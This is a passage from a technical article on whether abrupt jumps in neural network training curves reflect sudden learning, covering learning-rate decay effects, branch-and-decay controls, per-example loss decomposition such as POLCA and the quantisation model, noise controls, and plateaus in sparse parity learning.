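3. The slope pulls them back, but new batches keep throwing them off. They end up oscillating at an average height above the floor that is proportional to η.
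4. When the learning rate falls, the throws get smaller and the weights sink towards the floor. The loss sheds the extra height within the decay phase.

Suppose that the valley floor falls by 0.01 every 1,000 steps at the full learning rate, and that oscillation adds 0.2 to the loss. Over 10,000 steps, the loss falls by 0.1. The learning rate then falls linearly to zero over the next 1,000 steps. The valley floor falls by about 0.005 in that time, half as much as before, but nearly all of the 0.2 from oscillation disappears. The loss therefore falls about twenty times as fast as before, even though the network is moving more slowly along the valley.

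The size of the drop after a decay does not measure how much hidden progress the network had made. In the example, a decay after 1,000 steps would produce almost the same drop as one after 10,000, so the common claim that the decay reveals hidden progress is only partly right. A constant extra height hides how low the valley floor is, but the loss still falls as fast as the floor does. If the loss stays flat for a long time at a constant learning rate, even after averaging out the noise, this account does not by itself imply that progress continued underneath. That would require an extra assumption, such as noise that grows and cancels the gains. A pass/fail score can hide progress more easily, because the extra height could keep it near chance until the decay.

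### Evidence for the valley, and a simpler explanation

Wen and colleagues tested the picture on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it at a constant learning rate, took checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens, and computed the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite sides of a valley. When they instead decayed the learning rate from 20 billion tokens onwards, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the checkpoint before the decay to the one after it. Belloni and colleagues found both patterns in their language model and their image classifier.

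Averaging the weights is another test, since oscillations to opposite sides should cancel. Hägele and colleagues averaged the weights over windows of up to 2,500 steps during constant-rate training. The averaged model had a much lower loss than the current model, though not as low as after a real cooldown. *AMUSE* (2026) summarises experiments that filter the weight updates by direction. Updates along the flatter directions still reduce the training loss, but updates along the steep directions alone do not.

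All this supports the oscillation account, but the theorems behind it cover a narrower case. For noisy training, Wen and colleagues assume a single, perfectly straight river and noise that acts only across it, although a real network's weights can move in millions or billions of directions.

They also suggest where the steep sides come from. They made an artificial language in which nearly all residents of some cities had the same name, while names in other cities varied. They proved that the loss curves more steeply around its minimum when the names are harder to predict. They then trained GPT-2 further on this language, once at a constant learning rate and once with decay. Decay tended to improve predictions more for cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.39. On highly predictable names, the model trained with decay was slightly worse on average than the one trained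 at a constant rate.

If real text behaves like this, much of the drop in average loss comes from the network assigning more accurate probabilities to words that nobody could predict with certainty. A steep drop would then be poor evidence that the network had acquired a new skill. The correlation is moderate and the language is artificial, so the result justifies caution but doesn't establish a general rule.

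Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, offer a simpler explanation that needs no river. They study convex problems, whose loss surface is a single bowl, and use a known mathematical limit on how far the loss can be from its minimum at each step. With a constant learning rate, the limit after T steps is

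(DG/√T) × √(1 + H)

Here D is the starting distance from the solution, G is a bound on the size of the gradients, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1), which grows like the logarithm of T. A cooldown that takes up a fixed share of the run removes the logarithmic growth, and the limit on the loss drops abruptly as the cooldown starts. The resulting curve closely resembles the measured loss of a language model with 210 million weights. The loss need not follow this limit, but Schaipp and colleagues also found the drop in a lower bound and in a small convex problem that they solved directly. The drop is clear only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero during training.

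Neural network losses are not convex in general. Belloni and colleagues checked a weaker condition along the training path and found that it held almost everywhere, which makes the match less surprising. Their results are compatible with both explanations. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, still describe the mechanisms as "poorly understood". Both explanations produce a sharp drop without a new circuit, so the choice between them matters little for judging a jump.

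### Predicting the size of the drop

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, give a formula for the loss at every step s of a language model's training:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

L₀, A, C and α are positive constants fitted to measured curves. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, which is roughly how far the weights have moved. The term with S₁ shrinks as a power law, so it describes the slow improvement during the stable phase.

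S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen, with a delay. It is the running total of a quantity m, which changes at each step i according to

m(i) = λ × m(i − 1) + [η(i − 1) − η(i)]

The term in brackets is the latest cut in the learning rate, and λ is a number slightly below 1. Tissue and colleagues use 0.999, so a single cut keeps lowering the loss for a few thousand steps. If the learning rate never changes, S₂ stays at zero. If the learning rate rises again, m can turn negative and the loss goes up.

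For a model with 594 million weights and a maximum learning rate of 0.0002, they obtained L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. Putting these values into the formula shows what happens between steps 18,000 and 20,000 if the learning rate either stays constant or falls in a straight line to zero:

| Source of the fall in loss | Constant rate | Decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ term | 0.012 | 0.006 |
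| S₂ term | 0 | 0.047 |
| Total | 0.012 | 0.053 |

The decay makes the loss fall more than four times as fast, even though the contribution from S₁ halves. This matches the river-valley example.

Tissue and colleagues fitted their formula's constants to two runs of 20,000 steps, then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs that used different learning rate schedules. The average error was about 0.2%. The formula describes the loss curve and doesn't prove any mechanism, but a researcher can fit it to a run as a baseline and look for drops that the learning rate doesn't explain. This baseline can miss small changes. An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.8 is about 0.006, and a skill that affects only a few words in a thousand could appear abruptly and change the average loss by less than that.

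In experiments where the learning rate fell and then rose again, the loss kept falling for a while after the learning rate began to rise. A learning rate cut may therefore cause a score to jump a few hundred steps later.

### Branch and decay

The direct control is to repeat the cooldown from several points in a run at a constant learning rate. The experimenter saves checkpoints before, during and after the suspected change, then trains a separate branch from each one, lowering the learning rate to zero in the same way each time. The experimenter then plots each branch's final loss and score against the step at which the branch began.

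If the branches' end points trace a smooth curve through the point where the original run jumped, the network was improving gradually and the cut in the learning rate produced the jump. If the end points also jump between two neighbouring branches, the learning rate does not fully explain the jump. The main run may also stay at chance while its decayed branches do well. Either the network already had the ability and oscillation was masking it, or the network learned it during the decay. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints on the main run helps to separate these two cases, because it reduces the oscillation without further training.

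Hägele and colleagues used this design for a different purpose, to avoid training a separate model for each run length. They trained a model with 210 million weights for 200,000 steps and started a cooldown every 20,000 steps, without changing the training data mixture. They conclude that the loss of models made this way improves predictably with scale, much as it does for separately trained models. This supports the view that the average loss improves gradually. However, the branches were too far apart to distinguish a 500-step transition from a 15,000-step one.

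They also trained a larger model, with a billion weights, and tested it on standard benchmarks. Some scores rose noticeably when the cooldown began and others did not, and the paper doesn't explain why. A smooth loss across branches therefore can't substitute for measuring the disputed score, and each branch needs to be evaluated on the same test that showed the jump.

The decay should be the same length in every branch, because a longer decay removes more of the extra loss. With the constants above, S₂ reaches 0.11 after a 2,000-step decay and 0.15 after a 4,000-step decay. Branches also should not start just after a loss spike, a brief surge in the loss that is common at high learning rates. Wen and colleagues found that such branches typically end with a loss at least 0.01 higher, which could be mistaken for a sudden change in the network. They recommend waiting until the loss has settled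 or branching from a checkpoint saved before the spike.

The cost is moderate. Ten branches of 2,000 steps add 20% to a 100,000-step run.

### Changes in the training data

In many runs, researchers change the training data and the learning rate at the same time. Aksenova and colleagues did this when they trained MiniLingua, a model for 13 European languages. In the last 10% of training, they lowered the learning rate to zero and switched to a mixture with 30% high-quality text, such as books, news and encyclopedias. The loss dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the better data, but the experiments above show that lowering the learning rate could have produced a drop by itself, so we can't separate the two causes from this run alone.

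Developers combine these two changes deliberately. Kotha and Liang (2026) note in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that developers save the data they care about most for the end because the loss falls much faster during the decay. The two changes also affect each other. In their experiments with a model of 150 million weights, Kotha and Liang placed a small amount of mathematical text at the end of training. Confining the decay to the last 10% of the run, instead of spreading it over the whole run, had about the same benefit as using 28 times as much mathematical text.

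Separating the effects of new data and learning rate decay requires four training runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of old or new data with a constant or decaying learning rate. Because the data and the learning rate interact, changing only one at a time may miss part of the effect.

If the training data changes partway through a run and the new text is easier to predict, the training loss falls at the first new batch, before the network has learned anything from it. Measuring one checkpoint's loss on both the old and new data mixtures shows how large this effect is. This check takes little compute, so it is worth doing first. Measuring loss on the same test data throughout training removes the effect from the curve, though the network may still learn different things from the new text.

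### Warmup, instability and distance travelled

During warmup, the number of steps is a poor measure of how much training has happened. The learning rate is low, but the gradients are often unusually large, so the weights may move a lot or a little. Tissue and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating S₁ and S₂ as if the learning rate had been at its maximum from the start. For an early jump, a better approach is to record the distance that the weights travel at each step and add it up:

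distance(t) = ‖θ(1) − θ(0)‖ + ‖θ(2) − θ(1)‖ + … + ‖θ(t) − θ(t − 1)‖

If a score rises abruptly when plotted against steps but gradually against the distance the weights have traveled, the weights were just moving faster at the time. If it rises abruptly against both, faster movement alone doesn't explain it. The distance has to be measured during the training run, because the straight-line distance between two saved checkpoints leaves out the back-and-forth movement between them. Chen and colleagues also replotted the BERT transition on other time scales.

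Optimiser instability can produce a jump at any stage of training. When the loss spikes and then recovers, the recovery may look like a sudden improvement, especially if the only checkpoint before it fell on the spike. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) lists such spikes, known as slingshots, among the proposed causes of grokking. But many spikes are harmless. Aksenova and colleagues report several gradient spikes from which training quickly recovered.

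Instability also depends on the learning rate, η. In plain gradient descent, each step across a valley overshoots by more than the last if the valley's curvature exceeds 2/η, and training often stays close to this limit. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable state in many language-model runs, with models of up to 787 million weights. The state disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for example after decay.

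One can test whether a spike caused a jump by restarting from a checkpoint saved before the spike and training at a lower, constant learning rate. If the jump still happens without a spike, the spike was not necessary. The jump will probably happen later, but the delay alone is weak evidence that the spike mattered, since at half the learning rate the network needs about twice as many steps to reach the same S₁. Comparing the runs at equal S₁ accounts for this.

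Replotting against distance makes a jump during the decay phase look even steeper. Belloni and colleagues found that the weight updates were much larger in the stable phase than in the decay phase, so the decay takes up even less of a distance axis than of a step axis. In the example from Tissue and colleagues' formula, the decay covers 10% of the steps but only about 5% of S₁. The test for such a jump is to continue the original run past the learning rate cut at a constant rate, with the same data, and see whether the score still jumps.

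## Break average curves into examples and skills

A reported loss is usually an average over thousands of test examples. If the examples improve suddenly but at different times, the average can still fall smoothly, so a smooth curve doesn't show that the network learned smoothly. An abrupt drop in the average is more informative, because the slope of the average at any step is the average of the individual slopes, so at least some examples must be improving at least as fast as the average. Plotting each example's loss separately shows which examples those are, and can also reveal jumps that aren't visible in the average.

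### Averaged learning curves in psychology

*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts psychologist William Estes's 1956 warning that infinitely many sets of individual learning curves can produce the same average. Suppose 100 rats each go from 0% to 100% correct in a single trial, with one rat making this jump on each of trials 1 to 100. Their average rises in a straight line. If all 100 rats instead improved by one percentage point per trial, their average would follow the same line. A histogram of scores at trial 50 would distinguish the two groups, because the first would have half its rats at 0% and half at 100%, while every rat in the second would be at 50%.

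*Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, lists group averaging as one reason researchers came to think of learning as slow and gradual. When Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam analysed individual animals in 2004, they found that many went abruptly from hardly responding to responding at close to their final rate.

But individual curves can also be gradual. Harris fitted curves to data from individual rats learning to approach a food tray. The rats often started late, but their response rate then rose relatively gradually. A model in which learning builds up from the first trial, but affects behaviour only above a threshold, fitted the data equally well.

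### The quantisation model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the same idea to neural networks. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls along a smooth power law even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", and that the network either has a skill or lacks it. In the simplest version, each example depends on one skill, and the share of examples that depend on the k-th most common skill is

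p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The positive number α sets how quickly the frequencies fall off. ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1.

The network learns the most common skill first, then the next most common, and so on. Say that an example's loss is 1 before the network learns the relevant skill and 0 afterwards. After n skills, the average loss is the share of examples that depend on the skills still missing:

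L(n) = p(n+1) + p(n+2) + p(n+3) + …

For large n, this sum is close to the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, divided by ζ(α+1). The integral equals n^(−α)/α, so

L(n) ≈ n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. If the first skill takes T steps, the n-th takes T × n^(α+1). By step S the network has therefore learned (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the loss falls in proportion to S^(−α/(α+1)).

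With α = 1 and T = 1,000, the n-th skill arrives at step 1,000 × n², and the loss falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps:

| Skill | Step at which it arrives | Share of examples that depend on it | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 60.8% | 0.392 |
| 2nd | 4,000 | 15.2% | 0.240 |
| 5th | 25,000 | 2.4% | 0.110 |
| 10th | 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.058 |
| 100th | 10,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.006 |

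Each skill is learned in a single step. The first few steps are easy to see in the average, but the tenth lowers it by only 0.006 and later ones by even less, so the curve begins to look smooth even though each skill is still learned abruptly.

In the model, sudden events add up to a power law, but gradual learning can produce the same curve, so a power law doesn't imply sudden events. Suppose the loss on each skill decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency. The loss on a skill then depends only on its frequency multiplied by the number of steps, so the same pattern moves on to rarer skills as training continues. The average loss again falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). But if the tenth skill is half learned at step 100,000, its transition width is about 317,000 steps.

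*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) develops a more general theory that appears to include the quantisation model as a limiting case. It suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than finishing one before starting the next. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They also treat the skills as independent, though they think a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others could be more realistic.

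### An experiment with 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on a task whose skills had known frequencies, using a dataset that combined 500 sparse-parity puzzles. Each input had 500 control bits, exactly one of which was on, followed by 100 task bits. The active control bit indicated which three task bits the network had to check for an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed the formula above with α = 0.4, so in a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common puzzle came up about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

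The experiment trained small networks with one hidden layer on 500 puzzles for 200,000 steps. The loss on each puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped, generally earlier for more common puzzles. The average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly, approximately as a power law.

The time to learn a puzzle was proportional to its frequency to the power −0.81, instead of the −1 predicted by the theory, so rare puzzles took less extra time than expected. The average loss also fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The faster learning of rare puzzles explains only part of this gap, since putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the prediction to just 0.35. The limited number of puzzles probably contributes too, because the derivation assumes infinitely many skills, whereas here the loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500.

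This experiment convincingly shows that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. But Michaud and colleagues built the separate skills into the data, and each skill was a puzzle that networks were already known to learn after a plateau. The experiment therefore can't show whether ordinary text has the same structure.

### Single tokens in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia family of language models on about 10 million individual tokens of ordinary text. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers and back. The loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

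Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling the first kind of token "monogenic", because its loss seems to depend on a single skill, and the second kind "polygenic". The polygenic explanation is possible but hard to disprove, since enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. The histogram test is also inconclusive. If every token depended on one skill, the losses on individual tokens would fall into two separate groups. They don't, but a mixture of skills per token would blur the groups. Michaud and colleagues accept that a smooth underlying process may be the simpler explanation. They also warn that the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

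Michaud and colleagues then looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the gradient each token produced, assuming that similar gradients point to the same part of the network. Many groups made sense to a human reader. In one, the model had to continue a numbered sequence. If skill frequencies cause the power law, the group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about 1.08, and the measured value was about 1.24. This is weak support, because the method's error was larger than that gap when it was tested on the parity puzzles, where it gave about 1.1 and the true exponent was 1.4.

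These Pythia curves compare finished models of different sizes. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) followed single tokens through training. They trained a 124-million-weight model five times, with a different random start and data order each time, and measured the loss on a million unseen tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on many individual tokens had sudden drops and rises. For instance, in a text about an app-building tool named fastlane, the model at one stage became much worse at predicting "lane" after "fast".

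Many of these peaks and dips appeared in all five runs. For a typical token, the curve from a second run was closer to the curve from the first than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. This measure compares whole curves, so two runs can match simply because the token ends up easy to predict in both. The total amount by which a token's smoothed loss rose during training is more relevant, and it had a correlation of 0.79 between runs. If the loss on a token rose for a while in one run, it tended to do so in the others, which is hard to explain by noise alone.

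Neither number measures how fast the changes happened. Chang and colleagues smoothed the curves on a logarithmic time axis, and their last checkpoints were 25,000 steps apart, or 2.5% of the run.

### How POLCA splits the loss

If a token depends on several skills, even its own loss curve is a kind of average. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split the loss twice, first by example and then by the direction in which the weights moved. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to all the weights at once. The method is called POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, and it works as follows:

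1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most steeply, at right angles to all the directions already chosen. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss increased over the run.
2. For each example x and direction b, estimate how much the movement along b changed the loss on x between one checkpoint and the next:

   change(x, b, t) ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ(t))⟩ × ⟨b, θ(t+1) − θ(t)⟩ + correction

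The first factor is the slope of the example's loss in direction b, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. The correction accounts for curvature and made very little difference in practice.
3. Add up these changes from the start of training to get a separate "projected loss" curve for each example and direction.
4. For each direction, drop the examples whose projected loss increased, then group the rest by the shape of their curves. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves unusual curves ungrouped.

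Suppose the weights move by 0.1 in direction b, and an example's loss has a slope of −2 in that direction. The movement lowers the loss by about 0.2. If movement in another direction raises the loss by 0.15 over the same steps, the example's total loss falls by only about 0.05. The ordinary curve hardly moves, while the two projected curves change visibly.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough with the same formula as Chen and colleagues, which finds the step where a curve bends upwards most sharply. They call a breakthrough hidden if the average date across a cluster comes after the overall loss has levelled off. Taken literally, the formula marks the end of a drop in a loss curve, because a falling curve bends upwards as it flattens out. A drop that began before the plateau and finished during it could therefore count as hidden. Reversing the formula's sign would date the start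 of the drop instead.

### What POLCA found

The first experiment used a transformer with about 9 million weights, trained for 10,000 steps to add three-digit numbers. The overall loss levelled off at about step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the network on 1,250 sums, each with four output digits, and checked whether the clusters matched two properties they could label exactly: the digit's position, and whether getting it right required carrying a 1 from the column to its right.

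Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but not the carries. The purest cluster contained 51% carries, which is about what one would expect from digit position alone, since roughly half of all hundreds digits involve a carry. The projected curves did much better:

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
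|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each example | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Loss split along high-curvature directions (POLCA) | 97% | 35.5% |

In the table, splitting the loss by direction helps find examples that need the same skill, and random directions work nearly as well as high-curvature ones. But late breakthroughs appear almost only along the high-curvature directions. A pure cluster of carries is therefore not evidence that the network learned to carry in a late jump.

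The 97% also somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it is the best result from many clusters across up to 50 directions, whereas the ordinary loss curves gave only one set of clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction because they performed well on this task. But carries made up 95% and 90% of the second- and third-best clusters, so the main finding doesn't depend on one lucky cluster.

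The second experiment used a model with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps, and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. The analysis excluded 4 of the 30 directions, along which the average loss had increased. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description, meaning that one or two parts of speech accounted for at least 70% of its examples at a given position. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of the projected curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Clusters based on the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

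The English result is more suggestive than conclusive. Nouns and punctuation are so common that some clusters would get a simple description by chance, and Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the labels by hand after looking at the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. Sorting the same tokens into random groups of the same sizes would show how often simple descriptions arise by chance. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe POLCA's clusters as concepts the model learned abruptly. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dating formula doesn't measure how long a change took.

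### Searching for jumps in noise

Among thousands of noisy curves, some will show steep drops by chance. If 5,000 tokens had a constant true loss and each was measured at 200 checkpoints with a random error of standard deviation 0.1, the largest fall between neighbouring checkpoints would be about 0.4 for a typical token and about 0.7 for the most extreme one. A fall of 0.7 means that the measured probability of the right token has doubled, which would look like abrupt learning if that token were plotted alone.

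The formula for the start of a breakthrough doesn't protect against this, because every curve has a point where it bends most sharply. If a cluster's curves contained only noise, their dates would be scattered over the whole run. In a 10,000-step run, the average date would be near step 5,000, well after the plateau began at step 1,000, so the cluster would count as a hidden breakthrough.

The random directions are the nearest thing to a control in the POLCA experiments. They produced only 3.1% hidden breakthroughs, so the method doesn't find late jumps everywhere. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because in a network with 9 million weights, a random direction captures only a tiny part of any movement, whether it comes from learning or from noise. The weights oscillate much more along high-curvature directions, where the loss rises steeply on both sides, when the learning rate stays constant,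 as it did here after a short warmup. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the steepest directions probably reflect oscillation, which is why they discarded directions with no overall improvement. But a direction with a small early gain followed by thousands of steps of oscillation would pass that filter.

A stronger test needs a control that contains the noise but no jumps. A researcher can make one by smoothing each projected curve heavily, subtracting the smooth version from the original, shuffling what is left in blocks of neighbouring checkpoints, and adding it back to the smooth version. Every example needs the same shuffle, because a single fluctuation in the weights changes the loss on many related examples at once. The researcher then runs the same clustering and dating on the new curves, and repeats the shuffle and the analysis perhaps a hundred times. If the real data yield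 35% hidden breakthroughs and the shuffled data usually yield 30%, noise could account for most of them.

Another precaution is to find the jump in one set of examples and confirm it in a second. If a cluster appears to consist of carries, the researcher can generate 1,000 new sums that require one and measure their average loss in the same direction, around the step where the jump appeared in the first set. Averaging over 1,000 examples makes independent errors about 32 times smaller. The jump will probably look smaller in the second set, since the search favoured curves in which noise had exaggerated it.

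New examples from the same run can't rule out a fluctuation that affected all carries at once. To test for that, the researcher has to train again with a different random seed. The new network will arrange its weights differently, so the researcher can't reuse the original directions and has to compare groups of examples instead. If the skill is real and shared, roughly the same examples should group together again, and their jump should take a similar number of training steps, even if it starts earlier or later.

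### What a sudden drop on one example means

An abrupt drop in the loss on a single example is stronger evidence of a sudden change in the network than an answer that flips from wrong to right. In the earlier example, the margin on a two-choice question climbs steadily for 100,000 steps. The right-or-wrong score flips in a single step, but the loss has a transition width of about 42,000 steps. If the loss instead falls most of the way within 1,000 steps, and the drop passes the checks for noise, the network's raw scores for that example must have changed quickly.

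It is much harder to say why they changed. A new circuit may have formed, or an existing one may have started to influence the output. Several parts that each grow gradually may also add up to a sharp change. A broad shift in how the model predicts text can also produce one. Chang and colleagues found that their models' predictions most closely resembled simple word frequencies at around step 1,000, then the statistics of word pairs, and later those of longer sequences. During such a shift, the loss could change sharply on any token for which the old and new ways of predicting disagree, without the network having learned anything specific to that token.

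Adding directions does not solve the problem, because the projected loss for a direction b is the slope along b multiplied by the weights' movement along b. It can jump because the weights suddenly moved further along b, or because changes elsewhere in the network made the example more sensitive to b. In the second case, the important change happened outside b. Plotting the slope and the movement separately would distinguish these cases with little extra work.

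Some drops in loss may also reflect a change of preference rather than a gain in ability. In the English experiment, one cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and another contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Along one direction, the loss fell on one cluster while it rose on the other. A model that began to favour one kind of continuation would produce this pattern even if it couldn't tell the two constructions apart. The falls were generally larger than the rises, which suggests some real improvement. A clearer test is whether the model assigns each continuation more probability in sentences where it belongs and less where it doesn't.

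## Look for progress during a plateau: sparse parity and other algorithms

If a plateau and a sharp rise remain after the checks so far, the next step is to look inside the network for something that grew while the score stayed flat. Researchers have studied this most closely in sparse parity, where simple mathematics explains why most of the learning does not show up in the score.

### Why partial knowledge earns nothing

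If each of an input's n bits is written as +1 or −1, the label is the product of k hidden bits. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a light bulb wired to k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k always changes whether the bulb is on.

Suppose the label is x₁ × x₂ × x₃, and a learner has found x₁ and x₂ but not x₃. On an input with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the label is −1 if x₃ is +1, and +1 if x₃ is −1. Both cases are equally likely, so the learner predicts the label no better than chance. The same is true if it finds all three coordinates but also multiplies by a wrong fourth one. As Barak and colleagues point out, the label is uncorrelated with the product of any set of coordinates except the correct one, so testing a nearly correct set doesn't reveal that it is close.

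A network can also be partly right about all the hidden coordinates at once. Say it estimates the sign of each one separately, gets each right with probability r, and multiplies the estimates. If the errors are independent,

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (2r − 1)^k

With k = 3, accuracy is 50.4% when r is 60% and 56% when r is 75%. It takes about 62,500 test examples for an accuracy of 50.4% to typically be two standard errors above guessing.

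The formula resembles p^L for long answers, but a long answer has separate tokens to score, while sparse parity has only one output. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (Ma, 2026) studies a variant that allows partial credit. The network had to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on along an 11-bit string. When the score for getting every position right was 39%, accuracy per position already averaged 89%. The all-correct score first reached 80% twenty passes through the data later. Accuracy per position is an ordinary output score, and it is enough to show the progress in this variant.

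### How widely the plateau occurs

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on sparse parity, including ordinary networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with a wave-shaped response. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 coordinates, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered. They varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. In their 15 main network designs, every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs, at the best of four learning rates. A fifth of runs is a low threshold for reliability, but the result shows that success doesn't require a special set-up. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

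Nearly all the designs produced a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. The exceptions were wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k. Error in these networks fell from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

The training times were close to a known computational limit. A method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs a number of operations that grows roughly as n^k. For n = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 possible sets of three coordinates, but more than a billion sets of all sizes. Training times grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k, even though nothing in the networks' design favored small sets. The exponent was larger for longer inputs, so training was close to optimal speed only on small puzzles.

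### Could training be a blind search?

During a plateau, training may be a random search that continues until it finds the solution by chance. If so, the plateau hides no gradual progress.

In the simplest version of random search, each step tests one random set of k coordinates and succeeds with a small fixed probability. The waiting time is then memoryless, so a run that has failed for 10,000 steps has the same expected remaining wait as a new run. About 6.7% of runs would also finish within a tenth of the median time, or 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues did a million runs and found none that finished in far fewer steps than the median.

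They also repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples, and the runs took similar times to converge. The starting weights therefore largely determine how long a run takes. If training were a blind search, the time would instead depend on chance during training.

If each hidden unit searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many units should find the answer about a thousand times faster. Barak and colleagues tried widths of up to three million units and found that training time stopped falling beyond a certain width.

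Edelman and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later found that luck matters more when training data are scarce. Wide networks then succeed more often because they are more likely to contain a few neurons whose starting weights happen to suit the hidden set, and those neurons can identify it from fewer examples. This is a kind of parallel search, but the luck is in the starting weights, so it doesn't support the memoryless account.

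The scarcity of early finishes is evidence against blind search, but a search that had to find several pieces one after another would also produce few early finishes. The direct evidence for hidden progress comes from the gradient.

### How the gradient picks out the hidden coordinates

Barak and colleagues explain the mechanism with a single neuron. Its output is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is the negative of the label times the output.

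1. At the start, the neuron is active only when most coordinates are +1. The average slope of the loss with respect to weight i is therefore −E[y × xᵢ × M(x)], where y is the label, E is the average over all inputs, and M(x) is 1 if most coordinates are +1 and 0 otherwise.
2. If coordinate i is hidden, it appears twice in y × xᵢ and cancels, because (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1. This leaves a product of k − 1 coordinates. If coordinate i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and y × xᵢ is a product of k + 1 coordinates.
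3. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product than with the longer one. The slope is therefore steeper for the hidden coordinates.

A function's Fourier coefficients are its correlations with products of coordinates, and the Fourier gap is the difference in strength between the coefficients for shorter and longer products. With five coordinates, two of them hidden, the slope is −3/16 for the weights on the hidden coordinates and +1/16 for the others. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights on the hidden coordinates are about 1.019 and the rest are about 0.994. This neuron can't compute the product of the hidden coordinates, but its two largest weights already show which coordinates are hidden.

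In practice, each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the slope. The gap also shrinks as n grows, and measuring it clearly takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With small batches, most of each step is noise, but the noise partly cancels over time while the signal adds up. Suppose the signal moves a weight by 0.01 per step and the noise moves it by 1 in a random direction. After 100 steps, the signal has moved the weight by 1 and the noise by about 10. After a million steps, the signal has moved it by 10,000 and the noise by about 1,000.

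The theorem for ordinary networks applies only when k is even, the weights start from a special symmetric arrangement of +1s and −1s, and a batch contains on the order of n^k examples. With batches that large, the right coordinates stand out after a single step, so the theorem doesn't cover the small-batch runs with long plateaus. The support for those runs is numerical. For small inputs, Barak and colleagues calculated the gap exactly and often found one of similar size with other starting weights. In a neuron with a wave-shaped response, the gap grew during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

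### Hidden growth can also be abrupt

They proved that the error of their idealised network stays near 50% for most of the run, even though the relevant weights are growing. The network splits the input into k equal blocks with one hidden coordinate in each, computes a weighted sum of every block and multiplies the sums. The weight on each hidden coordinate grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other hidden coordinates, while the irrelevant weights stay at their initial values.

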